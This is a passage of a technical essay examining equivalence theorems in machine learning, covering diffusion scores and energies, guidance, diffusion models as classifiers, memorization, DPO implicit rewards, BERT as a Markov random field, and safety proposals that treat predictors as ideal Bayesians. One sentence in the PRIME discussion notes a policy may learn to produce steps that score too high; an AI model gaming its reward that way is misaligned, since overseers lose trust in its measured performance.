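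where $p_f$ is the distribution the model generates and $\mathrm{MSE}_\sigma$ is the mean squared error at noise level $\sigma$. A small excess denoising error therefore limits the error in the distribution, much as a small excess log loss does. The bound is demanding at low noise, where the same excess counts a million times as much at $\sigma=0.01$ as at $\sigma=1$. Nobody can evaluate it for photographs, because the best possible denoising error is unknown.

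### A score that may not be a gradient

The true score is the gradient of $\ln p_\sigma$, or equivalently minus the gradient of the energy $-\ln p_\sigma$. Dai and Du therefore include diffusion models among the energy-based models. But most diffusion networks directly output one number per pixel and colour, and their design doesn't guarantee that those numbers form the gradient of any function. For example, arrows that circle a point can't be a gradient, because a gradient points uphill, and following the arrows around the circle would mean climbing the whole way yet returning to the starting height.

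A field is a gradient exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. The Jacobian is the table of how strongly each output responds to each input, so symmetry means that output $i$ responds to input $j$ just as output $j$ responds to input $i$. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, 4.7 million pairs of entries must match at every image. The optimal denoiser's Jacobian is always symmetric because it equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by $\sigma^2$, but a trained denoiser's Jacobian isn't guaranteed to be.

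Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, measured asymmetry as the fraction of the Jacobian's squared size that is in its antisymmetric part. This fraction is 0 for a gradient, 1 for a pure rotation, and about 0.5 for a matrix of random numbers. A standard score network trained on CIFAR-10 had an asymmetry of 0.0019, so the antisymmetric part was about 4 percent as large as the whole Jacobian. On three other image datasets, the asymmetry was between 0.0007 and 0.0023. Trained networks are therefore close to being gradients, but the difference is measurable.

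They also trained a version with a penalty on asymmetry, and another that outputs a single energy and differentiates it to get the score, which guarantees that the score is a gradient. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The adaptive sampler chooses its own step sizes. Lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better.

| Network | Asymmetry | Network evaluations, adaptive sampler | FID, adaptive sampler | FID, 1,000 evaluations |
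|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0019 | 170 | 7.48 | 2.50 |
| With penalty | 0.0008 | 124 | 7.21 | 2.48 |
| Gradient by construction | 0 | 343 | 16.66 | 10.97 |

Reducing the asymmetry by more than half reduced the computation needed for sampling by 27 percent but hardly changed the images. Removing it entirely made everything worse. That seems to conflict with *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?* (Salimans and Ho, 2021), which found that networks restricted to gradients can do as well as unrestricted ones if their structure is comparable. Chao and colleagues even took their energy design from that paper.

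The difficulty may be in training rather than in the restriction itself. Thornton, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, attribute it to a noisy loss and to the extra differentiation step, which lacks the stabilizing features of modern networks. They trained an ordinary denoiser, then fitted an energy whose gradient approximates it, and got better images than earlier energy-based diffusion models. On photographs of animal faces, they also found that a well-trained score network is approximately a gradient except near zero noise. This exception matters because people usually want the density of clean images, which is the density at zero noise.

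In *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models*, Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on two-dimensional data from a simulation method whose output distribution has no known formula. They trained ten networks and averaged the curl of the learned scores, which measures local rotation and should be zero. It was nonzero both for these data and for a mixture of two Gaussians whose exact score they knew. In *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory*, Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2026) describe the curl as "small but non-zero". The samples were still good. For the mixture, the average of $x^2$ was 1.063 (the exact value is 1.0625), though the average of $x^8$ was about 3 percent too high.

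### Why the samples survive, and what doesn't

Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On Gauge Freedom, Conservativity and Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Diffusion Models*, explain how a field that isn't a gradient can still produce perfect samples. Write the network's output as the true score plus a remainder $r$. The sampler then produces exactly the right distribution if, at every noise level,

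$$\nabla\cdot r+r\cdot\nabla\ln p=0.$$

This condition means that $r$ carries as much probability into every small region as out of it. For example, when a round, bell-shaped cloud of points rotates about its centre, every point moves but the cloud looks the same.

They prove that any field splits uniquely into a gradient and a remainder of this kind, and that sampling is exact if and only if the gradient part equals the true score. Being a gradient is therefore unnecessary. It is also insufficient, since a field can be the gradient of the wrong density. The squared error splits in the same way, into the error of the gradient part, which affects the samples, and the size of the remainder, which doesn't. (Aarts and colleagues derive a similar split but require only $\nabla\cdot r=0$. The loss weights errors by the density, so in general the cross term vanishes only under Horvat and Pfister's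 condition.)

All the asymmetry in the Jacobian comes from the remainder, because the Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric. This fits the results of Chao and colleagues. The theorem applies to infinitely small steps, but a real sampler takes finite ones. Following a rotation uses extra steps without improving the image.

The defect matters more when someone wants the energy itself. Adding up the score along a path should give the difference in log-density between its ends, but if the field has curl, the answer depends on the path. An image's density can still be computed without an energy by following a deterministic version of the sampler from the image back to noise, though this requires many network evaluations. Standard Monte Carlo methods correct their errors by accepting or rejecting each step according to an energy difference. Aarts and colleagues needed this correction for their physics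 problem, so they trained a network that outputs an energy. *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (November 2026) similarly treats the distinction as possibly secondary for generating images but essential for probabilistic reasoning.

Combining models also calls for energies. Adding the energies of "contains a dog" and "is on a beach" favours images that satisfy both. To get images that satisfy either one, Dai and Du use

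$$E_{A\text{ or }B}(x)=-\ln\big(e^{-E_A(x)}+e^{-E_B(x)}\big),$$

and the gradient of this is an average of the two gradients with weights that depend on the energies, so the scores alone aren't enough. Horvat and Pfister add another use, which is estimating how many independent directions of variation the data have around a point. A gradient field guarantees the right conclusion there, while an unrestricted one might mislead.

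In some newer models, even perfect training wouldn't produce a gradient. Equilibrium matching, for example, trains one field for all noise levels without giving the network the level as an input. In *Give Me a Brake!*, Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026) point out that the best such field is an average of the fields for the separate levels, with weights that depend on the input. An average of gradients with varying weights need not be a gradient. When it isn't, a model that can only output the gradient of an energy has an error that training can't remove. Multiplying that gradient by a learned positive number at each input relaxes the restriction, and doing so lowered the FID of their smallest ImageNet model from 60.2 to 46.1.

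### The implicit classifier in guidance

Image generators usually take a label or caption $c$ as a second input. By Bayes' theorem, $\ln p(c\mid y)$ equals $\ln p(y\mid c)-\ln p(y)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $y$. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, take gradients and substitute the denoising formula:

$$\nabla\ln p(c\mid y)=\frac{f(y,c)-f(y)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is the gradient of a classifier, which points toward images that fit the caption better. The right side requires only denoising the image twice, once with the caption and once without it. Classifier-free guidance, a widely used technique, multiplies this difference by a number $\omega$ and adds it to the score without the caption. With $\omega=1$, the result is the score with the caption, and a larger $\omega$ exaggerates the caption's effect.

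The two scores can be subtracted for any network, but the result is the gradient of a real classifier only if both denoisers are optimal. Subtracting also makes the relative error larger. If the two scores differ by 5 percent of their length and each has an independent error of 1 percent, the difference is off by about 28 percent, and guidance multiplies both the difference and its error by $\omega$.

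Even with perfect denoisers, guidance with $\omega>1$ doesn't sample from $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^\omega$, the distribution that the formula suggests. The sampler would need the score of that distribution after adding noise, but guidance sharpens distributions that already contain the noise, which gives a different result. For example, squaring a bell curve with variance 1 halves its variance, and adding noise of variance 1 then gives 1.5. Adding the noise first gives 2, and squaring then halves it to 1. Thornton and colleagues call the choice of $\omega$ heuristic and describe such weighting methods as poorly understood. Guidance is useful because people like the images it produces, so its success isn't evidence that the network contains an accurate classifier.

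### Using a diffusion model to classify

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* tests the classifier reading much more directly. Li and colleagues take an image, add noise to it, and have the model predict the noise once for each candidate caption, such as "Samoyed dog" and "Great Pyrenees dog". They repeat this at many noise levels and choose the caption with the lowest average error. "Zero-shot" means the model was never trained on labelled examples for the task.

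The justification combines Bayes' theorem with a known bound. A suitably weighted sum of the prediction errors gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the image given the caption. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, the caption with the highest $p(x\mid c)$ is also the most probable given the image. This Bayes step is exact for whatever distribution the model represents. Using the bound instead of the probability is an approximation, as is Li and colleagues' equal weighting of all noise levels.

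The prediction error depends much more on the random noise than on the caption, so thousands of independent trials wouldn't separate the captions reliably. Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise for every caption and compare the errors pair by pair, which cancels most of the variation.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, a public text-to-image model, correctly classified 61.4 percent of 2,000 ImageNet photographs into 1,000 possible classes. CLIP ResNet-50, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 58.2 percent, and the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 scored 76.8 percent. Li and colleagues chose between two ways of measuring the error separately for each dataset, which may slightly inflate the diffusion model's scores. Winoground, a harder benchmark, pairs captions that use the same words in different orders, such as "some grass in a mug" and "a mug in some grass". Stable Diffusion got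 38.5 percent of the examples right and OpenCLIP got 33.0 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 89.5 percent for people.

Those models all had different training data. For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet against ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain unusual or difficult images of familiar objects. The figures are percent correct.

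| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 20.8 | 39.9 |
| Diffusion model | 79.1 | 30.2 | 33.9 |

The result on ImageNet-A is striking, but that dataset was built from images that had fooled an ordinary classifier, which may favour a model that makes different mistakes. On ObjectNet the diffusion model did worse than both classifiers.

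The method is slow. Classifying one ImageNet photograph with Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds, even though the procedure dropped unlikely classes early. At that rate, the 2,000 test photographs would take a single processor 23 days. Thiry and Guth instead trained one network to both denoise and classify, which can classify an image in a single pass. They also cite later work by Jaini and colleagues, who found that generative classifiers' errors resemble human errors more closely than ordinary classifiers' errors do.

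This equivalence holds up better under finite training than most. The classifier only needs to rank the captions correctly, and any denoising error shared by all captions cancels. The test images also don't seem to need to resemble the training data closely. Only about 3 percent of the ImageNet test images would have passed the filters for Stable Diffusion's training set, mostly because the others are too small.

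However, the evidence for this is the measured accuracy, not the theorem. When Li and colleagues tried the error weights from the likelihood bound, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.1 percent with equal weights to 74.0 percent. Equal weights may have worked better because the model was trained with them. But if the method succeeded because it estimates likelihoods well, the weights from the bound should have helped. The accuracy is also little evidence of whether the resulting class probabilities are calibrated, since choosing the best caption uses only their order.

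### The optimum that would only copy

Like a classifier that memorizes its labels, a diffusion model that exactly minimized its training loss would miss the true distribution, and it would be almost useless. Suppose the training images are $x_1,\dots,x_n$. As far as the training loss is concerned, no other images exist, so the best denoiser outputs a weighted average of them:

$$\hat f(y)=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\propto e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

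Suppose the squared distance from $y$ to one training image is 4 less than to another. At $\sigma=1$ the nearer image has about 7 times the weight, at $\sigma=0.5$ about 3,000 times, and at $\sigma=0.1$ about $10^{87}$ times. As the noise goes to zero, the nearest training image gets all the weight, so sampling from a model that perfectly minimized its training loss always ends on an exact copy of a training image.

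Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested when real networks behave like this. They trained pairs of denoisers on face photographs, using from 1 to 100,000 photographs per network and giving the two networks in each pair no photographs in common. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs, each network reproduced its own training images almost exactly. With 1,000, the output resembled a training image but was distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled photographs in either training set.

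This is strong evidence against memorization, because two networks that copied different photographs couldn't agree. As the training set grew, the denoising error on training images generally rose and the error on new images fell, until the two were essentially equal at 100,000 training images. So the most useful network had a training loss well above the minimum.

The two networks could agree without having learned the true distribution, since both could share the same bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore also used artificial images for which the best denoiser's behaviour is known from theory. On images with smooth regions separated by smooth contours, the networks were close to optimal. On images that vary in only a few ways, they kept some content that an optimal denoiser would remove. The networks seem to favour wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image, which suits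 photographs better than some other data.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain more exactly what can stop a network from copying. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends mainly on a surrounding patch of the input, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. A network restricted in this way can't compare the whole noisy image with whole training images, so it can't reach the copying optimum. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser under these restrictions. It compares each patch with patches from the training set and pulls it toward those that match. The matching patches can come from different photographs and positions, so the result is a new image, a kind of mosaic. According to *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), the training patches that guide each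 part become less noisy as sampling proceeds.

The theory predicts particular images, so Kamb and Ganguli could compare it directly with trained networks. After they adjusted one setting that varies with the noise level, its predictions had a median $r^2$ of between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets (1 is a perfect match). The theorem still describes an optimum, but only among functions that such a network can express. This restriction replaces the false prediction that trained models only copy with one that is quantitatively good.

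The comparison covers only networks built entirely from convolutions. Many large image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other, so they aren't restricted to local patches in the same way. Several groups had reported by 2023 that large models can still copy some of their training images. A large training set makes copying harder for a network to learn, but it doesn't change the minimum of the training loss.

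## How equivalence claims steer research

Later work can repeat an equivalence theorem without its conditions. The conditions are in the proof but not in the paper's title. A later paper cites the title's version in a single clause, and someone then builds a method or plans an experiment based on it. The cases below include only those where these steps are visible in print, so they show that this happens but not how often.

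### The belief that DPO makes reinforcement learning unnecessary

*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) describes a language model that answers customers' online reviews. Its developers chose DPO because it is simple and has worked elsewhere, and they also cite Rafailov and colleagues for its "mathematical equivalence" to RLHF with a KL penalty. In their training pairs, the human reply always beats the alternative. The DPO loss has no finite minimum when labels are unanimous, so training never reaches the optimum that the equivalence describes. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to expect similar models from the two methods, though DPO may well have been a sensible choice.

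*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) goes further and reports that PPO performs worse than DPO, citing only the original 2023 DPO paper. Later comparisons had been less favorable to DPO. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), one group found PPO better when carefully tuned, and another found that DPO could match it given high-quality preference data. In the second group's experiments, better data improved results by 8 percent, and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5 percent.

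The opposite belief can also go further than the evidence supports. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 compared answers from a PPO model and a DPO model. PPO won 42 times, DPO won 30 times, and there were 28 ties. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step. Winning 58 percent of the decided comparisons is an advantage for PPO, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary, and most of Malik and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs did no better than DPO.

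### Two routes to the same optimum

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it should ever do better than training the policy directly on comparisons. They first prove that both methods give the same policy if optimization is exact and the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards. This holds however few comparisons there are and whatever responses they cover. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best policy. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new responses from the policy doesn't add any.

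They then compared the two routes, holding almost everything else fixed. Starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia language model, they trained both a policy, using ordinary "offline" DPO, and an explicit reward model on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the "online" version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and they ran DPO on those pairs. The two versions used the same loss and settings but different training pairs.

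The online version did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. It raised that policy's score on the objective that both methods are supposed to optimize, so offline training had not reached the optimum that the theorem describes. The experiment counts against the idea that an explicit reward model adds nothing, but not against the DPO loss, which both versions use.

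Swamy and colleagues worked through several explanations:

- A difference in regularization can't explain the gap, because both versions had the same penalty.
- If extra samples simply made optimization easier, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate.
- Explicit reward models might make better use of varied data, but online training still improved the DPO policy when all the summaries came from a single model.
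- Explicit reward models might cope better with unfamiliar text. They did, but they were also more accurate on new pairs from the original dataset, which needs an explanation of its own.

The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions. Fitting a reward model first therefore narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. One result that supports this is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

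This predicts that the gap should disappear where judging is no simpler than writing, and they tested two such tasks. With two-word summaries, online training gained at most about one percentage point. The other task used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge that knew the reference could copy it out, so judging and writing are about equally hard. Online training did not improve scores on this task, but another pass of offline DPO raised them slightly, so they had not hit a ceiling.

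Both predictions could easily have failed, so their success is fairly good evidence. But the tests also changed other things. GPT-4o replaced the human labellers for the two-word summaries, and a reward model that has to guess an unseen reference may have been too inaccurate to help. The explanation also predicts that the gap closes with unlimited data, but the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points for every dataset size they tried. Finally, they argue that implicit rewards are less accurate because learning one means learning to generate. This fits badly with Razin and colleagues' model, which recognized Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly but could not produce any.

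Their more general point seems right. Policies and rewards convert exactly into each other, but going from rewards to a policy is much harder than the reverse, as with Blondel and colleagues' bijection. The equivalence theorem ignores the difficulty of both conversions.

### The implicit reward as a source of labels

Other researchers have accepted the claim that a DPO model is secretly a reward model and used it as one. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a DPO model to label its own training data. They sample several responses to each prompt from the model and use its implicit reward to choose the best and the worst. They then run another round of DPO on those pairs, with the current model as the new reference. This method, called DICE, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for one model and 9.4 for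 another.

The algebra of DPO suggests what such a round can do. Call the original reference model $\pi_0$ and the DPO model $\pi_1$. Since $e^{\hat r/\beta}=\pi_1/\pi_0$ for any weights, a perfectly trained second round with labels that follow $\hat r$ would give

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{\hat r/\beta}\;=\;\pi_0\,e^{2\hat r/\beta}.$$

In the ideal case, the second round produces the policy that the same reward would give at half the penalty weight. So it adds no information about what people want and only pushes the model further in the same direction. DICE always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, which pushes the model further still. The gains presumably come from a penalty that was too strong, or from a first round that fell short of its optimum.

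DICE needs the implicit reward only to rank a model's best responses above its worst more often than not, not to equal the true reward. Without a correction, the winners selected by the implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, so DICE's developers subtracted a penalty for length. They also mixed in pairs from the preference data used in the first round of DPO, because the implicit reward is "not a perfect proxy" for human preferences. They report results competitive with those from explicit reward models trained on the same data, although in Lin and colleagues' similar experiment, labels from an explicit reward model worked better.

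### Rewards for single steps

In mathematics, developers often want a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not just the answer, but labelling steps by hand is expensive. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proposes training only on whether the whole solution is correct, with the reward written as a log-ratio between the trained model and a reference model. The log-ratios of the tokens so far then score the steps so far.

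Part of this is an exact identity. For any weights,

$$\beta\sum_{i\le t}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;x,y_{\le t}\right],$$

because the probability ratios of the remaining tokens average to one when the reference model writes them. The score after $t$ tokens is therefore a kind of average of the final scores that the reference model would reach from there, weighted toward the best ones. This guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own final scores. It doesn't guarantee that the final scores are right, and a network with random weights satisfies it too.

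The evidence that the scores are useful comes from experiments. On a standard set of competition problems, these models did better than the baselines with much less data. Adding step labels from an existing dataset did not improve results further, possibly because the model had already learned what those labels contain, or because the labels weren't very good.

PRIME uses the same scores during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as keeping a separate model for the implicit reward and obtaining token-level rewards from it using only labels for final outcomes. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), those rewards go directly into the estimate of how much better than expected each token was. Because PRIME derives its rewards online as training produces new solutions, it can use the identity without assuming that an old reward stays accurate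 as the policy changes. Adding up imperfect step rewards can still magnify their errors, and the policy may learn to produce steps that score too high.

### Choosing data, and a premise that outlived its test

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the implicit reward to choose which preference pairs to train on. They score both responses in every pair with an existing DPO model, subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's, and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest results. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained with DPO on each selection.

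| Preference data | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about a point each time. Most of the saving comes from redundancy in the data, since a random tenth of the pairs does nearly as well as the full set, and does better on Skywork.

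Qi and colleagues justify the method by showing that pairs with a small gap have a large gradient in DPO training. But the gap is computed with the model that selects the data, not the model being trained. In the model being trained, every pair has a gap of zero at the start of DPO, so the argument gives no reason to choose one pair over another. Qi and colleagues also set negative gaps aside as undesirable, although their method picks those pairs first. If the selecting model's implicit reward disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, as implicit rewards usually did in the tests described earlier, then it disagrees with the label of every selected pair. The method needs a consistent ranking of difficulty, not an accurate reward. Three different selecting models gave similar results, which fits this.

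Their background section contrasts explicit reward models, which "suffer from distributional shift", with DPO's implicit reward, which "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization". This conflicts with an earlier result that the paper doesn't cite. Lin and colleagues had found that the implicit reward was usually less accurate than an explicit reward model when prompts or responses changed.

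The sentence is true in one sense. An explicit reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the responses the model was trained to score, whereas the implicit reward is computed from the current policy and so always matches it. But this match is just the exact identity, which holds equally well for a policy that is getting worse. Readers who want to know whether a reward model can handle unfamiliar responses will probably take the sentence as an answer and be misled. It may have survived because nothing in the method depends on it.

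### Endogenous rewards and token energies

LC-ERD, a method for training models to reason, is based on the assumption that a pretrained model's logits are soft Q-values. Chen and colleagues (not the group behind DICE) derive the endogenous reward from this assumption. To correct it, they sample 64 solutions for each problem, keep those that pass a check on the final answer, and combine them into a consensus distribution. They then add a term to the reward that penalizes steps that move away from the consensus.

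When they write out the full reward, the value function cancels:

$$R=\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a_h\mid s_h)+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(s_h)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(s_{h+1})\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(s_h)$ is the divergence of the current policy from the consensus at step $h$, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The remaining expression is the log-probability of each token plus the correction, which anyone could have proposed without mentioning Q-values. With a 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 46.2 percent before training, 53.9 percent with the plain endogenous reward and 65.2 percent with LC-ERD. Since LC-ERD also learns which final answers are correct, the last figure provides little evidence about the equivalence.

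He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, borrow from the classifier equivalence instead. They study agents that write long reasoning before each short action, such as a move in a puzzle. Treating next-token prediction as classification, they define the energy of a position as $-\ln\sum_v e^{z_v}$, where the $z_v$ are the logits of a frozen reference model. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, they ran the agent several times from each starting position and measured the variance of its reward. The average energy of the action tokens had a rank correlation of 0.54 with this variance, while the correlation for the reasoning tokens was about zero.

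They therefore reduced the weight of reasoning tokens in training and increased that of high-energy action tokens. Their smallest model's success rate on a small Sudoku rose from 16 to 81 percent. Their tests on WebShop, a simulated online shop, help separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the percentage of purchases that matched the user's instructions.

| Weighting of tokens | Success |
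|---|---|
| All tokens equal | 22.7 |
| Less weight on reasoning, energy switched off | 29.7 |
| The same, plus weights from the policy's log-loss | 26.2 |
| The same, plus weights from a log-likelihood difference | 29.4 |
| The same, plus weights from entropy | 30.9 |
| The same, plus weights from energy | 36.7 |

About half of the improvement needs no energy, and the rest seems to come from energy. However, this result is from one environment, and doubling the strength of the energy weights from their best setting reduced success from 39.8 to 25.4 percent.

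The classifier equivalence defines energy but doesn't predict the correlation. As with image classifiers, the training loss doesn't determine the energy's level. He and colleagues credit part of energy's advantage over entropy to the magnitude of the logits, which normalization discards. If so, energy's advantage comes partly from something the theory doesn't determine.

### BERT and the Markov random field

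Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, published an equivalence that was wrong, unlike the theorems discussed so far, which are true under their conditions. BERT is a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Because it doesn't write from left to right, it was unclear how to generate text with it. Wang and Cho argued that BERT is a Markov random field, a model that scores a whole sentence by multiplying several factors and then normalizes over all sentences. They computed the factor for each position from the logit that BERT gives to the actual word there when that word is hidden.

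They then derived that the probability of a word, given all the others, depends only on its own factor, which would make that probability equal to BERT's prediction. Colleagues pointed out that the word is also part of the input from which BERT computes all the other factors, so changing the word changes those factors too. Cho retracted the claim the same year in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*.

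Suppose that in two-word phrases ending in "tea", BERT fills the first position with "hot" 80 percent of the time and "herbal" 20 percent. Suppose it also predicts "tea" 10 percent of the time after "hot" and 40 percent after "herbal". *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a variant of the Markov random field that uses these probabilities as its factors. In that variant, "hot tea" scores $0.8\times0.1=0.08$ and "herbal tea" scores $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. The two phrases are therefore equally likely under the Markov random field, while BERT gives "hot" four times the probability of "herbal" before "tea". Better training wouldn't remove the mismatch, because BERT's predictions could all be correct.

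A weaker claim still holds, but only at the optimum. If BERT's predictions were perfect, they would all be conditional probabilities of the true distribution of text. Repeatedly hiding a word and sampling a replacement from BERT's predictions (Gibbs sampling) would then eventually produce text from that distribution, provided the procedure can get from any sentence to any other. Cho notes that there may be no joint distribution from which a trained BERT's predictions can easily be derived.

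The experiments didn't depend on the mistake. Wang and Cho generated sentences by Gibbs sampling and had people rate their fluency on a four-point scale. The two BERT models averaged 2.37 and 2.65, and GPT, a left-to-right model, averaged 2.80. BERT's sentences were much more varied than GPT's and about as varied as real Wikipedia text.

The abstract in the conference proceedings still presents Wang and Cho's original claim, so a reader who finds only that page won't learn about the correction. But *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) lists both the paper and the retraction among its references.

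### Why a flawed equivalence can still be useful

The BERT case is also a good argument for tolerating such claims, because the supposed equivalence suggested an algorithm that worked, and the correction then led to a better-founded algorithm. In a 2021 update, Cho points to work by Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who use BERT's predictions only as proposals and accept or reject each one so that the samples follow the Markov random field. In the tea example, this would turn BERT's four-to-one preference into an even split.

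Researchers have long used idealized equivalences in this way. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) calls writing a reward in terms of Q-values an "age-old trick" that has served imitation learning and reinforcement learning well. It uses the trick to learn step rewards from demonstrations when no outcome reward is given. The substitution changes the variables, and training then has to find good values for the new ones.

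Sometimes a method keeps working after its developers give up the equivalence. SimPO, a relative of DPO, drops the reference model and divides by response length, so the derivation from RLHF with a KL penalty no longer applies. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO and recommends it as the default. Swamy and colleagues used an idealized theorem to investigate why two methods differ in practice. They had proved that the methods must agree under certain assumptions, so when they measured a difference, they knew an assumption had failed and could test the candidates one by one.

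This defence holds for algorithms, because people can run them and see whether they work. It is much weaker for beliefs about what a model is. The sentences that Wang and Cho sampled from BERT were not evidence that BERT was a Markov random field, and they would have been just as fluent if nobody had believed it was one.

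## Safety arguments that treat a predictor as an ideal Bayesian

Some proposals for safe AI assume that a network trained to predict will come close to an ideal Bayesian, which weighs every hypothesis by the evidence and outputs the resulting probability. Its answers would depend only on its data and its starting assumptions, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone. This assumption comes from a theorem about the minimum of log loss.

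### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Suppose a network trains on many short records, each from a different task. A hidden quantity $\theta$ stays fixed within a task, and the observations $x_1,x_2,\dots$ are independent given $\theta$. For example, each record might be a series of flips of a different coin, where $\theta$ is the coin's unknown bias. The network predicts each observation from the ones before it.

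The population loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of the next observation given the earlier ones. By the rules of probability, this is

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta,\qquad \pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\propto\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta).$$

The prior $\pi(\theta)$ is how often each $\theta$ occurs among the training tasks. The posterior $\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})$ is the prior updated on the observations $x_{1:n}$. The optimal output averages the predictions under every $\theta$, weighted by the posterior.

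If every bias is equally common and a coin has landed heads 3 times in 4 flips, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. The probability that the next flip is heads is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^4(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac46.$$

A network that just counted and answered 75 percent would have an excess loss of 0.017 nats here. After four heads in a row, the count gives 100 percent and risks an infinite loss, while the Bayesian answer is 5/6. (The network doesn't have to represent the bias to get this right. Two thirds of the training records that begin this way continue with heads, and it could simply learn that.)

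Part of the Bayesian description holds for any weights. A model that assigns probabilities to the next observation also assigns a probability to every sequence, and its predictions are exact conditional probabilities under that distribution. If the sequence probabilities don't depend on the order of the observations, the model is exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem then guarantees that its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over some hidden $\theta$, but that prior is guaranteed to be the right one only at the optimum.

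### Early evidence

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that language models learn from examples in a prompt by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on a small artificial dataset, and both learned in context. Larger models learned in context better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so the loss alone didn't determine this ability.

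The models were also sensitive to the order of the examples, and sometimes did better with no examples. A Bayesian who knew the examples were independent would ignore their order. But the models had trained on documents, where order matters, so this doesn't refute the theory.

The best support comes from tasks where researchers can compare a network with a known Bayesian solution. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on prediction tasks and bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal workings were also similar, in that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues also show that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this training, so training that reaches one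 stays there. This doesn't show that training will reach one, and these tasks are much easier to cover thoroughly than human text.

### The martingale test

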